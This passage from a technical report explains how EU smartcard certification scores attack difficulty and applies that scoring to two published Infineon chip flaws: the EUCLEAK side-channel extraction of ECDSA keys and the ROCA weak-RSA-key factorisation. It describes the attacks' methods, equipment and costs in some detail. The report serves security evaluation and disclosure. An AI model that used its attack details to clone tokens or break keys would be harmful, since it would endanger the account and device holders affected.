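| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted: shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive: kept to particular teams at the vendor | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical: kept to vendor teams with a strict need to know | 6 | 5 |
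| | Critical+: known to only a few people | 9 | * |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Samples of the product | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | n/a |
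| | Restricted | 2 | n/a |
| | Sensitive | 5 | n/a |
| | Critical | 9 | n/a |
| | Not practical (known secrets only) | * | n/a |

An asterisk means the attack would be of no practical use, and a single asterisk puts the attack path in the high band. Laboratories can add a few points when the chip's package is hard to remove or when an attack needs several kinds of specialised equipment.

In the attack rating, an expert can invent an attack or rebuild one from a research paper, while a proficient attacker can follow a procedure and adjust the settings. Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price. It is standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. A workstation for electrical glitches is standard, a high-end laser workstation is specialised, and a high-end focused ion beam is bespoke. ENISA allows this rating to change if attackers can rent the machine, a possibility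 Anderson and Kuhn warned about in 1996.

The final score is the sum of both phases. Suppose an expert needs five weeks to devise an attack with public information, a handful of chips and specialised equipment. Identification scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, a total of 13. A proficient attacker then repeats the attack in less than a day with the same equipment, which scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 9. The combined score is 22, so the chip could keep AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4 or 5. If the repeat attack instead took an expert more than a month, the score would be 29. If the first attacker had also needed a document under a non-disclosure agreement, it would be exactly 31.

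A device can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if one expert could break it in a little over a month, and each later device in the same time, using equipment that costs less than €200,000. That is ample protection for a bank card that gives access to a few hundred euros, but it may not be enough for a single device whose secrets are worth millions.

### How the two phases change a score

The general Common Criteria method does not separate identification from exploitation. Smartcard evaluators do, because a card issuer has to consider both how hard an attack is to demonstrate the first time and how hard it is to repeat once somebody has published a script. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker writes down everything and passes it to a stranger, but acknowledges in a footnote that this isn't always realistic, since rival criminal groups may not share what they learn.

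The rule gives low scores to designs with a common secret. If all devices contain the same master key and the first attack extracts it, a second attacker has nothing left to do, so exploitation normally earns no points and the whole score has to come from identification. Even an attack that needed over a month, several experts, critical internal documents and multiple bespoke machines would score only 25 points (5, 7, 6 and 7), six short of the top band. Chips with individual keys score higher because each one has to be attacked afresh.

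Whether an attack counts as practical can depend more on how the card is used than on the chip. If a card holds only its own keys and the issuer blocks it within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless and does not count as practical. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. For evaluators who need a general limit on attack time, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a card generation.

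Samples have a similar limit, which depends on *n*, the number of products the vendor expects to make. For identification, an attack becomes impractical when it uses up 2,000 chips or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, the limit is the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). With 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 and 248 chips.

Part of a score may come from the vendor's secrecy. Evaluators can find weak spots much faster with open samples, which are special chips that run test software without the usual protections, or samples with known secrets, which are chips whose keys the evaluator knows. The laboratory calculates the score for attackers with and without such samples and normally uses the lower result. But if the attack is impractical without them, the vendor controls them, and the vendor formally asserts that no ordinary device has the same feature, the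 attack counts as impractical and cannot cause the chip to fail the evaluation. This reasoning is sound for a thief with a stolen card but weaker for an attacker who can bribe an employee, because the points for confidential documents and controlled samples no longer apply once those leak.

The certificate shows only the grade, so a chip that barely reached 31 points looks the same as one that reached 45. The buyer also cannot see which factors the points came from.

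### What a few months of testing can find

ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, in addition to the analysis that decides what to test. For a composite product, which adds software to a certified chip, it expects one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains its reasons to the certification body.

The evaluators have to consider a catalogue of attacks that covers physical intrusion, disabled sensors, faults, side channels, leftover test functions, weak random numbers and software flaws. FIPS 140 testing does not include side-channel attacks. The evaluators and the certification body choose which attacks are relevant, and ENISA encourages the evaluators to look for new ones.

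Much of the score is still an estimate. Evaluators often don't carry out the exploitation phase, and they need not finish an attack once it is clear that it would work. They rarely spend more than three months attacking one product, so they extrapolate for longer attacks, and they may use the row for more than four months only if measurements support it. The vendor can challenge the score before certification, and the certification body decides if the vendor and laboratory still disagree.

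The certificate therefore means only that competent evaluators, in a few months, found no attack rated below 31 points. An attacker who spends two years on the chip, or who has an idea nobody has published, may find one that takes less effort, as researchers did with the EUCLEAK attack on Infineon chips.

Scores also fall over time. When a laboratory invents an attack method, the time and skill spent inventing it count towards the score at first. After a date the certification body sets, they no longer count for other products, because the method is by then standard for attackers. Equipment also gets cheaper, and ENISA expects to revise the price bands.

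### Composite evaluation

A smartcard is built in layers, often by different companies: a chip, a cryptographic library, an operating system and an application. Retesting every layer for each new card would be slow and expensive, so in a composite evaluation the laboratory examines the new layer and relies on earlier results for the certified platform underneath.

The first laboratory writes a special report on the platform for the second. EUCC requires the two laboratories to share the relevant information, as well as the two certification bodies. The second laboratory then checks whether the new software follows the platform's security instructions, and attacks the software and platform together. It may use open samples to set up its own tests, but not to repeat the evaluation of the platform. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), for example, lists NXP's JCOP operating system on the company's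 SN300 secure element at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 and a package of composition requirements. The STMicroelectronics security target also includes composition requirements.

The method has weak points where the software relies on the platform. ENISA mentions software that uses the platform in ways its makers did not foresee, developers who replace the recommended countermeasures with their own, and platform functions that the first security target left out. The second laboratory is supposed to catch all of these in one to three person-months.

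Reuse also means that certificates are not independent. If fifty cards share a chip and library, their certificates may all rest on one laboratory's work on that library, and any flaw it missed is in all fifty cards. A buyer who wants two different sources of protection should compare the platforms named in the security targets, not just the brands. The age of the platform's evaluation also matters, because a card certified this year may depend on attacks that a laboratory tried several years ago.

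### Validity and changes to the product

EUCC certificates last at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. As with FIPS 140, an active certificate does not mean that anyone has attacked the product recently. A vendor can ask for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product against current attacks. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that expires later. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Each year, national authorities must also check at least 4 per cent of certificates, chosen partly by risk.

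When the vendor changes the product, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. The 2025 amendment defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, such as an editorial correction. A minor change leads to a maintenance report, a short public document attached to the original certification report, rather than a new certificate. A major change may reduce the assurance and requires a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. The amendment's examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability.

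Maintenance reports deserve a sceptical reading. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 pre-EUCC reports for products with vulnerabilities found after certification. In one case, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and updated the manual to keep it disabled. Another report, issued three years after certification, covered fixes for three flaws that were public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, but their reasoning is in an impact analysis that isn't public. EUCC still doesn't require ENISA to publish that analysis.

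EUCC eases the dilemma that FIPS 140 creates over urgent patches. A vendor can have its patching process evaluated along with the product. If a critical vulnerability then appears, the vendor may release the fix immediately, before the re-evaluation, but must submit the patch to the laboratory within five working days.

### When someone finds a flaw

Vendors with EUCC certificates must watch for vulnerabilities in their products and publish a way for researchers to report them. When a possible flaw turns up, the vendor must analyse it and, where applicable, calculate its attack potential with the same points table. If the flaw affects a platform, the vendor must also warn the holders of certificates that depend on that platform.

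The AVA_VAN grade determines what happens when someone finds a flaw in a certified product. A flaw is called residual if only an attacker stronger than the certificate covers could exploit it. A 26-point attack on an AVA_VAN.4 chip is residual, so the certificate can stand, but the same attack on an AVA_VAN.5 chip contradicts the grade. The vendor must then report the flaw to the certification body without undue delay and propose a remedy for the body to review. If no remedy exists, the body must withdraw the certificate. This can happen with chips because their hardware can't be patched.

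The certification body may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days while a remedy is pending, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. During the suspension, the vendor must notify its customers and stop advertising the product as certified, although the certificate formally remains valid. A buyer should therefore check the certificate's status on ENISA's website as well as its expiry date.

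The vendor still makes the first judgement on a new flaw, and it has a commercial reason to score the attack at 31 rather than 30. The certification body can demand the vendor's information, and other national authorities can ask for a second look. But the vendor sends its full analysis only if it concludes that the flaw probably affects the certificate, so an optimistic score may go unchecked outside the company until a researcher publishes the attack.

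## Scoring a real attack: the EUCLEAK key extraction from Infineon chips

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), published in September 2024, describes an attack on one of the most common families of chips certified at AVA_VAN.5. Roche, who works at the small French security company NinjaLab, recovered a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci login token after about five minutes of measurements. The flaw was in a cryptographic library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplies with its secure elements, and it had been there for about 14 years. The paper gives enough detail about his time, methods and equipment for anyone to score the attack with the smartcard points table and compare the result with the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

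### The one-time number behind each signature

When someone registers a YubiKey with a website, the chip inside creates a private key for that site and sends the site the matching public key. At each login the site sends a new challenge, the chip signs it, and the site checks the signature with the public key. FIDO, the standard for this kind of login, mainly uses the ECDSA signature method. Anyone who copies the private key can sign in as the owner, who may not notice because the token still works.

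For every signature, the chip draws a fresh random number, *k*. It multiplies a public starting point on an elliptic curve by *k* and takes one coordinate of the resulting point as *r*. It then computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *N* is a public constant, and "mod *N*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *N*. The signature is the pair *r* and *s*. An outsider knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*, and one equation is not enough to find two unknowns. But if *k* leaks even once, the private key follows directly:

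*d* = *r*⁻¹(*k* × *s* − *h*) mod *N*

An attacker therefore studies the steps in which the chip handles *k*. Roche first examined the multiplication by *k*, the longest part of the calculation, and found no weakness. He then noticed that a later step, in which the chip computes the inverse of *k*, took slightly longer for some signatures than for others. The inverse, *k*⁻¹, is the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*.

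### A calculation whose timing depends on the secret

Infineon's library found the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. To invert 5 modulo 17, for example, it divides 17 by 5 (quotient 3, remainder 2), 5 by 2 (quotient 2, remainder 1) and 2 by 1 (quotient 2, remainder 0), then combines the quotients to get 7. Someone who learned only the quotients could recover the number that the chip is inverting by running the divisions backwards. In this example, 2 × 1 is 2, 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, and 3 × 5 + 2 is 17.

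In a YubiKey the numbers are 256 bits long, and one inversion takes around 150 divisions. The library divides by subtracting shifted copies of the smaller number, so the amount of work depends on the quotient. A probe held over the chip picks up electromagnetic signals that show when each division starts and how long parts of it take. Each reading narrows the possible quotients, and a search program tries the remaining combinations. The search needs readings from only about the first half of the divisions, because *N* is public and the early quotients are enough to determine the unknown number.

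Infineon masked this step. The chip multiplies *k* by a random number *m* before the inversion and cancels *m* afterwards, so an eavesdropper recovers the product of *k* and *m* instead of *k*. But *m* is only 32 bits long and always odd, which leaves about two billion possible values. The attacker can test each one by dividing it out, multiplying the public starting point by the result and comparing the new point's x-coordinate with *r*, which is part of the signature. Pollard's kangaroo algorithm is faster. It needs only about 65,000 steps and finishes in seconds. For a 64-bit mask it would still need only about four billion steps, so Roche recommended a mask as long as *k*.

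### From a practice card to a YubiKey

A YubiKey never reveals its private keys, so nobody can use one to learn which signals correspond to which secret numbers. Roche looked for a similar device that would accept keys of his choice and found the Feitian A22, a cheap smartcard for programmers. Its chip is from the same Infineon family as the YubiKey's, the SLE78, though the chip and library versions differ slightly.

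The card could also check signatures, which YubiKeys don't do. Checking a signature requires inverting *s*, which is public, so Infineon had left out the mask. Roche could give the card known numbers and measure the same algorithm running on them without the mask.

It still took him two years, with long breaks. By early 2022 he had found the timing leak and the 32-bit mask. In spring 2023 he designed an attack, but the leak he knew of then gave too little information, and he gave up that summer. He returned in early 2024, worked out exactly how the library divides, and found more timing differences. The attack succeeded on the card on 21 March and on the YubiKey on 5 April.

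For the YubiKey, he opened the plastic case, placed a probe with a half-millimetre coil over the chip and recorded 200 signatures. The practice card had given him a catalogue of 179 reference signals, which covered only divisions with small quotients. Six of the 200 recordings had only small quotients in the first half, so he used those. He matched their signals to the catalogue mostly by hand, which took a little under 24 hours. The search then recovered *k* from five of the six, any one of which was enough to compute the private key. The sixth failed because he had misread two signals.

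Roche estimates that an attacker would need the token for less than an hour, and that automatic matching would cut the later analysis to less than an hour too. The first estimate assumes the attacker can open and reclose the case without leaving traces, which Roche did not try. A colleague who had earlier taken apart the whole YubiKey 5 range found the wireless and FIPS versions hard to open and destroyed them in the process, so the plastic case gives some tamper evidence on those models.

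Each website has its own key, so the attacker has to record a new set of signatures for every account, and may also need the owner's password to make the token sign. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle to someone who wants access to one particular account, and the equipment fits in a backpack.

Thomas Roche's basic setup for the EUCLEAK attack cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, he used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

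He also tested two newer Infineon chips. On the Optiga Trust M, which is for connected devices, he found the same link between timing and numbers when it checked signatures, but he did not extract a key. The Optiga TPM, a security chip for computers, gave a weaker signal. He saw a pattern with the right number of divisions, but this did not prove that the leak was exploitable. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, later provided better evidence when it confirmed that updated software had fixed the flaw in several Infineon TPMs, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

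### Two weeks with a home-made probe

In late 2024 a client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack, and its hardware team had two weeks to do it. The team could not get a commercial probe in time, so they made one by bending the core of a thin cable around a half-millimetre drill bit (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). They held it in a piece of copper tube from a discarded heating part. The signal was so weak that they needed three amplifiers in a row.

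Their target was a tiny security key that signs only after someone touches it, so they soldered on a relay to imitate a finger. They captured complete recordings and could make out the inversions and the small timing differences inside them. They ran out of time before capturing those differences clearly enough to extract a key, and they had not started the analysis.

Kondziela counts this as a success, and it shows that a skilled team working from a published description can get the signal quickly and cheaply. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the attack, which took the original researcher far longer than the measurements. Kondziela also considers the Infineon chip one of the hardest targets available, so the team's speed does not mean the chip is poorly protected in general.

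### Counting the points

BSI, its French counterpart ANSSI, Infineon and NinjaLab do not appear to have published an attack-potential score for EUCLEAK. The scores below are unofficial estimates from applying ENISA's smartcard table to Roche's account. The central column uses the most natural reading of each entry, and the last column gives the highest score a vendor could reasonably defend.

| Entry | Central estimate | Highest defensible |
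|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 (over one month) | 6 (over four months) |
| Identification: expertise | 5 (expert) | 7 (multiple experts) |
| Identification: knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 |
| Identification: samples | 0 (fewer than 10) | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 3 (specialised) | 3 |
| Identification: practice card | 0 (public) | 2 (restricted) |
| Exploitation: time | 3 (under one day) | 4 (under one week) |
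| Exploitation: expertise | 2 (proficient) | 4 (expert) |
| Exploitation: knowledge and samples | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **30** |

The attack's central total is three points below the score required for AVA_VAN.4, the grade of Infineon's TPMs, and nine below the score required for AVA_VAN.5, the grade of its other secure elements. Accepting the vendor's position on every disputed entry would add eight points, enough to meet AVA_VAN.4 but one point short of AVA_VAN.5.

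The time for identification is uncertain because the project had many breaks. It spanned two years, which suggests more than four months of work, but ENISA reserves the "more than four months" row for cases where measurements justify it. One person did the work, and ENISA wants evaluators to use the "multiple experts" row for expertise only in very specific cases. A vendor could still argue for that row because the attack combined side-channel measurement with cryptography, which ENISA lists as separate fields.

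The practice card falls under ENISA's rule on "sibling products", which are products on the market that resemble the certified one but have fewer protections or more functions. If anyone can buy the sibling but it is not public knowledge that it can serve as a substitute, the attacker earns two points for finding this out. The Feitian card fitted that description before September 2024, but its use as a substitute is now public, so the attacker earns nothing. Even the earlier two points are doubtful for a certificate that covers only the chip and its library, because software developers can load their own keys onto such a chip in normal use, and ENISA does not count this as special access.

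In the exploitation phase, an attacker who already has the catalogue of signals has to open the case, position the probe, record the signatures and run the analysis. A proficient attacker should manage this in a day if the matching is automatic. If it remains manual, opening the token and a full day of matching could take longer than 24 hours, and telling similar signals apart might need an expert. The higher scores for time and expertise therefore apply only if the matching has not been automated.

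A vendor who needed one more point might argue that the attack software is bespoke equipment. ENISA allows evaluators to treat complex, specially written software this way, which would raise the identification score for equipment from 3 to 5. But ENISA says they may count the software either as equipment or as time and expertise, so the vendor shouldn't get credit for it twice. If evaluators count the software instead of the second field of expertise, the total stays at 30. To reach 32, the vendor would have to show that the attack needed two experts even without the work of writing the software. The bespoke label matters more for TPMs, because ENISA says an attack with bespoke equipment should rate at least moderate, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4.

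A total of 22 fits ENISA's rules better than 18, because ENISA's list of examples classes workstations for electromagnetic measurements as specialised equipment. The total would fall to 18 if the equipment counted as standard in both phases. The case for that is the price of the basic setup, which cost about €10,000, ENISA's upper limit for standard equipment.

The score may also have fallen since publication. An expert who starts from the paper might now work out an attack on another chip with the same library in under a month, which would score 3 points instead of 5 and bring the total down to 20. NCC Group's experience makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the team stopped before recovering a key.

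All these totals assume that every device has its own secret. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) warns that an attacker could also recover the token's attestation key, which proves to a website that the token is a genuine YubiKey, and could then make convincing fakes. FIDO manufacturers normally put the same attestation key in a large batch of tokens so websites cannot use it to track individual users. If evaluators applied ENISA's rule on shared secrets to such a batch, the exploitation phase would earn no points, leaving only the 13 points for identification, which is too few for any grade.

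The advisory rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) gives the flaw the same score in the company's own affected token, the iShield Key 1. A CVSS score helps users decide how urgently to react, and it is lower when an attacker needs physical access. Chips certified at AVA_VAN.5 are supposed to withstand attackers with that access, so a flaw with a moderate CVSS score can still be a clear failure to meet the grade.

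### About 80 evaluations

Roche used public certification documents to trace the affected chips. He found four families, dating from 2010 to 2024, with 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports. These reports cover only the chips and TPMs themselves, so certificates for cards and passports that other companies built on them would add to the total.

The same German laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, carried out all 80 evaluations, and much of the library stayed the same from one to the next, so they were far from independent searches for the flaw. Evaluators at these grades had access to the source code. Thomas Roche, who found the flaw, worked without it and had to deduce the algorithm, the mask and the division method from electromagnetic signals.

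Part of the explanation may be that experts trusted the algorithm. Researchers had broken the binary version of Euclid's algorithm, but Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version. He quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe, to the best of its authors' knowledge, because nobody had published an attack on it. An evaluator who shared that view might have seen even a short mask as extra protection. But a variable running time in a calculation on a secret is a well-known warning sign, and the variable running time was what first caught Roche's attention. Evaluators also had reason to look closely at any leak in this step, because lattice methods, which date from around 2000, can recover an ECDSA key from just a few leaked bits of *k* per signature.

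### Patches, new certificates and old libraries

Roche notified Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the German and French agencies on 19 April 2024, more than four months before he published. Feitian replied that it had replaced the card years earlier and that none of its current products were affected. Roche examined one newer Feitian token, and its signals looked quite different from the old card's.

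Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and began shipping tokens with the new firmware on 21 May. Older tokens stay vulnerable because YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, which Yubico defends as protection against new flaws. Yubico has no replacement programme, and heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that it was refusing requests from individual customers. The affected products include the FIPS versions of the YubiKey 5 and of the YubiHSM 2, a device that stores keys for servers. They could pass FIPS validation despite the flaw because FIPS 140 does not require a side-channel test.

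Infineon told Roche on 26 July that it had a working patch that makes the mask as long as *k*. Roche declined its offer of a patched TPM to test because he could not verify the change without the source code, and left the check to the evaluation laboratory. In a conference talk, *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) said that Infineon had made no public statement as of March 2025.

The certification bodies responded mainly by issuing new certificates. On 3 July 2024, while the flaw was still secret, an SLE78 chip received a certificate that no longer covered any cryptographic library. This suggests that Infineon or BSI doubted the library could keep its grade, though neither publicly gave a reason. The chip could stay certified because the flaw was in the software.

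Some German identity cards issued between 2013 and 2020 contain SLE78 chips, but BSI told heise online that official documents in Germany do not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library, so the attack does not work on them. Several large smartcard makers also write their own libraries.

A patched library has since passed evaluation. On 1 October 2024, BSI (2024) certified a chip with version 3.35.001 of the library, which Roche lists as fixed, at EAL6 augmented. The next day it certified a TPM with new firmware at AVA_VAN.4, in a certificate that describes the changes only as "optimizations and bugfixes" (BSI, 2024). TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated both products. BSI told heise online that it had recertified three TPMs in all and was still analysing other products, and that manufacturers would inform their customers where necessary.

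However, the chip certificate of 1 October also covers version 3.34.000 of the library, which Roche lists as vulnerable. BSI includes ECDSA signatures among the functions of both versions and concludes that the product resists attackers with high attack potential. BSI may have scored the attack at 31 points or more. More likely, a new manual tells developers how to avoid the flaw, for example by adding a longer mask in their own software. The documents supplied with the chip include a new manual for the old library, issued by Infineon on 16 August 2024, and the certificate is valid only if developers follow the manuals. Only Infineon's customers can read the new manual, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

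Roche found twelve new certificates for Infineon chips between the disclosure and March 2025. Three were for the patched TPMs, and he marked the other nine, all at AVA_VAN.5, as including a vulnerable library. He knew of fixed versions for every chip family except the oldest, which includes the SLE78. *Zertifizierte Produkte*, BSI's list of certified products, shows that the chip certified on 1 October received another certificate in April 2025. A certificate dated after September 2024 therefore doesn't prove that a device has the fix. Confirming the fix requires checking the library version in the finished product.

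Many devices will never receive the patched library, because manufacturers usually cannot update it once a chip is in use. Roche still advises people to keep using affected tokens, because they stop phishing, which is far more common than attacks with a probe and an oscilloscope. He suggests adding a PIN or switching to another signature method where possible. Websites can also detect a copy in use by comparing the counter that FIDO tokens include with each signature. This advice is sound for a login token, because its owner wants to keep the key secret and can cancel the token if it is lost. It would not help the issuer of a pay-TV card, whose likely attackers are its own customers.

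## ROCA: the Infineon key-generation flaw that evaluators did not catch

An attacker needs the token in hand to carry out EUCLEAK, but can exploit ROCA, an older flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, with only the owner's public key, which many systems publish. Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and announced it that October. ROCA is short for the title of their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* by Nemec, Sys and colleagues. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices contained the flawed code, including identity cards, TPMs and login tokens.

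An attacker could calculate a copy of the private key on rented computers without opening or probing the chip, while the original stayed inside behind defences that worked as designed.

### How the library built its primes

An RSA key is built from two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N*, is public, and anyone who can factor *N* into *p* and *q* can compute the private key. In a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 bits, or more than 300 decimal digits. CERT-EU's *UPDATE RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017) estimated that an ordinary computer would need several quadrillion years to factor a properly generated key of that length.

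The usual way to find a prime is to draw a random odd number, test it, and draw another if the test fails. Each test is slow on a smartcard. Schubert (2017), in *ROCA*, a blog post from the security company RSA, points out that many users will pull a card out of the reader if it seems to hang. Infineon therefore used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which built every prime in this form:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

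Here *k* and *a* are random secret numbers, and *M* is a fixed product of small primes. For 2048-bit keys, these are the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701. Because 65537 is a prime larger than 701, none of its powers shares a prime factor with *M*. No candidate is therefore divisible by any prime up to 701, which saves the card the time of testing numbers that are.

A small example shows how the method works and how it limits the primes it can produce. Let *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, so *a* = 3 gives 17³ mod 210, which is 83. With *k* = 2, the candidate is 2 × 210 + 83 = 503, a prime. Of the 48 remainders that share no factor with 210, the powers of 17 reach only 12, so the method can never produce a prime that leaves one of the other 36.

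With the real *M*, the loss of randomness is much larger. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together supply only 99 bits of randomness. For a 2048-bit key, the sizes in the paper imply about 53 bits for *k* and 256 for *a*, so each 1,024-bit prime has only roughly 309 bits of randomness.

### Recovering a prime

The keys were vulnerable because a correct guess of *a* reveals almost all of *p*. The loss of randomness alone would not have been fatal, since nobody could guess 309 random bits.

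The mathematician Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows half the bits of *p* can calculate the rest. Knowing the remainder that *p* leaves after division by a large number works equally well. An attacker who has guessed *a* can write *p* as *x* × *M* + *r*, where *r* is the known remainder and *x* stands for the missing *k*. Coppersmith's method assembles polynomials in *x* that are all multiples of *p* when *x* equals *k*, and combines them into one with very small coefficients. At *x* = *k*, the combined polynomial is still a multiple of *p*, but its value is smaller than *p*, so it must be zero. That is an ordinary equation, and standard algebra software solves it. (In practice the software works with a power of *p*, but the logic is the same.)

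Trying every *a* would still take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts for a 2048-bit key. Nemec and his colleagues reduced this number by replacing *M* with the product of only some of its factors. A prime built from powers of 65537 modulo *M* has the same form modulo the smaller number, and *M* has 971 bits when the method needs only 512. An attacker can therefore discard the factors that add the most guesses. For 512-bit keys, discarding the factor 167 divides the number of guesses by 83 and loses about 7 of the 219 known bits, of which the method needs only 128. For 2048-bit keys, the best choice they found has 553 bits and leaves about 21 billion guesses, each of which takes a fifth of a second on one processor core.

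These are Nemec and colleagues' worst-case costs. On average an attacker needs half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | $4 × 10¹¹ |

The guesses can run in parallel, so the attack need not take 141 years. CERT-EU calculated that 1,000 rented machines would finish in 17 days at most. The ROCA team checked its estimates by factoring randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. For 2048 bits, it generated 137,000 keys on a vulnerable card, picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses and factored each within a week, so its estimate of the full computing time at that length is an extrapolation from measured speeds.

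Longer keys were not always safer. A 3072-bit key is far harder to break than a 4096-bit one, and a 1280-bit key is harder to break than a 2048-bit one, because the library used the same *M* for a whole range of key lengths and then jumped to a larger one. Keys from 992 to 1952 bits share a 475-bit *M*. The attack needs 488 known bits at 1952 bits, so it does not work on keys of that length. At 1984 bits the library switched to a 971-bit *M*, which gives the attacker far more known bits than the attack needs. Someone who followed the usual advice to choose a longer key could therefore have moved from a 1952-bit key that the attack could not break to a 2048-bit key that it could break for $40,305 or less.

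### A test by division

The public number *N* has the same pattern as the primes, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. Anyone can check for it with simple arithmetic. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing 10 × 10 by 11 leaves 1, so the remainders of successive powers alternate between 10 and 1. A public key from the library therefore always leaves 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while a properly generated key is equally likely to leave any remainder from 1 to 10.

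Four more primes make the test stricter:

| Divide by | Remainder of 65537 | Remainders possible for a library key | Random keys that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 1, 10 | 2 in 10 |
| 13 | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 | 6 in 12 |
| 17 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15, 16 | 8 in 16 |
| 19 | 6 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 16, 17 | 9 in 18 |
| 37 | 10 | 1, 10, 26 | 3 in 36 |

A random key passes all five checks with probability 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 480. The same primes allow a stricter test, because the exponent has to be the same in every row. The five sequences repeat after 2, 6, 8, 9 and 3 steps, so together they repeat after 72, and only 72 combinations of remainders can occur for a vulnerable key. Checking the combination cuts the pass rate for random keys to 1 in 17,280.

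The published tool applies this combined check using all primes up to 167. The check takes microseconds, and the chance that it wrongly flags a random 512-bit key is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴. It flagged all 3 million keys from the library and none of a million from OpenSSL.

This quick test helps owners find their weak keys and attackers choose targets before paying to attack them. Nemec and colleagues ran it on 4.7 million login keys of GitHub users and found 447 generated by the Infineon library, 237 of them short enough to factor. They found 2,892 more in a copy of the PGP key servers, where people publish keys for encrypted e-mail, and about a third of those could be factored. The chips most at risk were therefore the ones whose public keys were easiest to find, regardless of how well the chips resisted probes and lasers.

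### What the certificates covered

The affected library was probably version 1.02.013 and some later revisions. Nemec and colleagues write that it was in devices certified to Common Criteria EAL5+ and in FIPS 140-2 devices. Neither they nor CERT-EU name the FIPS modules, so readers cannot check the scope of a particular FIPS certificate. A weak key from the library still encrypts and signs correctly, so tests that only compare results with known answers would not expose it.

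The Common Criteria record is much clearer. In November 2015 BSI (2015) certified Infineon's M7892 B11 chip, with library version 1.02.013 as an optional component, at EAL6 augmented, with AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, which also evaluated the chips in the EUCLEAK case, attacked the chip with bespoke equipment and concluded that it resisted attackers with high attack potential. Infineon's TPM, which used Fast Prime in its firmware, was certified at a lower level, EAL4.

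The chip's target of evaluation included the RSA library, so Infineon could say, in its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, that BSI had certified the Fast Prime key-generation algorithm as part of the library. But BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, citing a clause in the law that governs the agency. Its table of cryptographic functions lists RSA encryption, decryption and signatures with the note "only modular exponentiation part", which is the calculation a chip performs with a key it already has. The table has no entry for generating RSA keys.

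This was not special treatment. BSI (2011) used the same legal exclusion for a different Infineon chip, evaluated at EAL5+ by another laboratory, T-Systems.

The exclusion could easily mislead a buyer. The same table lists RSA keys of 1976 to 4096 bits as having a security level above 100 bits, meaning that an attacker would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That rating is for RSA in general. An attacker could break a 2048-bit key that the chip generated with Fast Prime in at most about 2⁶⁴ processor cycles.

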